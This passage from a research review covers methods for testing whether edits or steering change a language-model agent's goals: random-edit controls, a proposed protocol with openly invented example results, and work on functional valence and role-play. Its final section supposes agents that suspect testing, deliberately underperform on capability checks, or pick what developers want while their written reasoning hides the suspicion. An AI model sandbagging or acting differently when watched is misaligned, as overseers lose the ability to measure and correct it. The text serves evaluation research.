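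Random edits help show whether the chosen direction matters. On Phi-3.5-mini, the intended edit gained 55 decisions, while a random edit of the same size gained 14. On Mistral-7B, the intended edit gained 12 while random ones gained an average of 29, so there was no reason to credit the intended direction. In the final tests on three further models, none of 59 random edits matched the intended one, but only one model met all of Li and Li's criteria for a repair. In that model, the edit touched only six decisions that had been correct, so the lack of damage is only weak evidence that the edit is safe.

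Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, looked for the cause of a different error. Their agents often asked which draft to send when only one matched the request. In models from five families, steering turned 72–100% of these needless questions into actions. Steering along random directions changed almost none, but it probably moved the activations much less, which makes it a weak control.

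In four of the five families, a probe showed that the model already represented the request as clear, so a failure to recognize this does not seem to explain the agents' behavior. When the researchers altered this representation in two of those families, the agents' decisions hardly changed. Training these agents to recognize clear requests would therefore target an ability they already had.

Zavattari and colleagues also tried to make the correction permanent by changing weights only in the layers where steering had worked. This edit consistently met all their criteria in one family, but in another it removed too many useful questions along with the needless ones.

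Sometimes the cause is outside the model. Some agents kept asking for information that the user had already given, and stopped only when the researchers changed the surrounding software to show the agents their own previous questions. Checking for such a cause should come before any edit.

### Preference, judgment or role-play?

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current evidence does not show that language models have functional valence, meaning states that function like pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model is conscious of them. A model might choose a task because it prefers that task, without any state like pleasure. It might judge the task to be valuable or going well, as a chess player can coolly judge a position. It might also play a character who enjoys the task.

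Williams considers the steering results of Gilg and colleagues the strongest evidence so far that a model compares options on a shared scale that drives its choices. But such a scale is only a weak sign of valence, because people and animals seem to have several ways of representing value that involve no pleasure. In the terms of the animal research, a vector that changes choices is at most evidence about something like "wanting" and provides little evidence about "liking".

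Role-play is a problem even for a researcher who cares only about goals. Gilg and colleagues' probe normally scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. An edit might likewise make the agent play a character, which a different prompt could undo. Williams notes the possible reply that preferences may belong to the character and not to the underlying model. If so, the experimenter should specify which character's goal the edit was supposed to change.

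Williams proposes four tests of functional valence:

- **Painkiller test:** The model chooses between buttons that steer it toward the supposed pleasant state, steer it away or do nothing. If the state matters to the model, it should repeat the first choice, especially when it starts in the unpleasant state.
- **Reward-learning test:** The model explores a maze, and the only feedback is steering after each move. It should learn to seek the squares that bring positive steering, keep doing so for a while after the steering stops, and change course if the experimenter reverses it.
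- **Persona test:** The experimenter steers the model toward different characters, such as a philosopher or a real estate agent. If the signs of pleasure change to suit the character, that points to role-play.
- **Ambiguity test:** Positive steering should make the model interpret ambiguous situations more favorably, as a good mood does in people.

The painkiller test could be misleading if the steering directly changes how readily the model repeats itself. In one study that Williams reviews, negative steering made a model doubt and retract its reasoning, so a model in the painkiller test might switch buttons without seeking relief. It would help to turn the steering off before the next choice, as Ettenberg and Camp did when they waited for the drug to wear off before testing their rats. Williams also acknowledges that a model playing a gloomy character could pass the ambiguity test.

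### A proposed protocol for goal edits

The following proposed protocol combines the animal tests with the studies above, and nobody has validated it as a whole. For example, suppose an agent that collects articles for a library tends to choose astronomy over botany, and a developer edits it to prefer botany.

| Check | What the experimenter does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Tells the agent to find astronomy articles and scores its success | A lost ability |
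| Equal-cost choice | Offers an article on either topic for one action | A difference in the work required |
| Rising cost | Raises the price of one topic, then of the other | A preference too weak to affect what the agent gives up |
| Devaluation without feedback | Says that the library needs no more botany articles, then records the first choice | A fixed tendency to select botany |
| New settings | Replaces the search command with a menu, and changes the wording and the agent's assigned role | A change tied to one command, prompt or character |
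| Random edit of equal size | Repeats the checks after many random edits | An effect that any disturbance would produce |
| Retesting | Repeats the checks in new conversations and after unrelated training | A temporary or fragile change |

In the two choice tests, the experimenter should hand over whichever article the agent picks, so that failed searches do not influence later choices. The experimenter should also run every check on the unedited copy. If the developer trained the edit into the weights, they should also give another copy a similar amount of training on unrelated material, much as control animals have surgery without a lesion.

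The number of random edits limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of N random edits have at least as large an effect as the intended one, a simple estimate of the chance of such a result is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 19 random edits, p cannot fall below 0.05. With the 59 that Li and Li used, the minimum is about 0.017.

Suppose the developer tries three edits, and each halves the number of astronomy articles the agent collects in an ordinary session. The results below are invented.

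| | No edit | Changed goal | Damaged ability | Suppressed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy articles collected in a session | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Finds an astronomy article when told to, by any route | 95% | 95% | 48% | 95% |
| Chooses astronomy at equal cost, using search | 70% | 35% | 70% | 35% |
| Chooses astronomy at equal cost, using a menu | 70% | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| Topic it will pay extra for, using a menu | Astronomy | Botany | Astronomy | Astronomy |
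| Chooses astronomy by search once botany is not needed | 95% | 92% | 95% | 40% |

The agent with a changed goal can still find astronomy articles, but it prefers botany whether it uses the search command or the menu, and it will use extra actions to get it. When the library no longer needs botany articles, it returns to astronomy, so its new preference depends on what the articles are for. The agent with a damaged ability chooses astronomy as often as before but fails to find the articles. The third agent avoids only the command that searches for astronomy. It still prefers astronomy when it can use a menu, and it keeps avoiding the command even after botany articles become useless.

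Suppose random edits of the same size leave the agent choosing astronomy about 70% of the time, and the first edit gives the same results when the experimenter repeats the test. A changed goal would then be the best explanation, but a false belief could produce the same pattern. For example, the edit might have convinced the agent that the library's astronomy articles are unreliable. The experimenter could ask separate copies of the agent whether the articles are reliable, then give the edited agent good evidence that they are and see whether its old preference returns.

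Real edits may also combine these effects. An edit strong enough to change an agent's goal can damage its abilities, so the experimenter should run the protocol at several edit strengths and look for one that changes the agent's choices but leaves its abilities intact.

### When the agent suspects a test

All of these checks rely on the agent acting as it would in ordinary use. But some models write that they suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

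An agent that suspects it is being tested might deliberately underperform on the capability control, which would look like a damaged ability. In the choice tests, it might pick whatever it thinks the developers want, even if it has to give up a lot to get it. It might also read the devaluation message as a hint about the right answer. New settings and retesting do not help if the agent recognizes each one as a test.

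If an agent suspects it is being tested, an edit can appear to change its goal when it hasn't, or a real change can be hidden. Suppose an agent chooses astronomy 70% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 20% when it does. If the unedited copy is suspicious in half its runs, it will choose astronomy 45% of the time overall. An edit that leaves the goal alone but makes the agent suspicious in 90% of its runs would reduce this to 25%, which could easily be mistaken for a changed goal. Now suppose both copies are suspicious in 90% of runs and the edit doesn't affect their choices in those runs. If the edit halves the preference for astronomy in the remaining runs, from 70% to 35%, the overall figure will fall by only 3.5 percentage points.

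The experimenter could compare how often the edited, unedited and randomly edited copies mention being tested, but an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it, because its written reasoning can be incomplete. The agent's choices during real work, where people use the articles it collects, would be better evidence.
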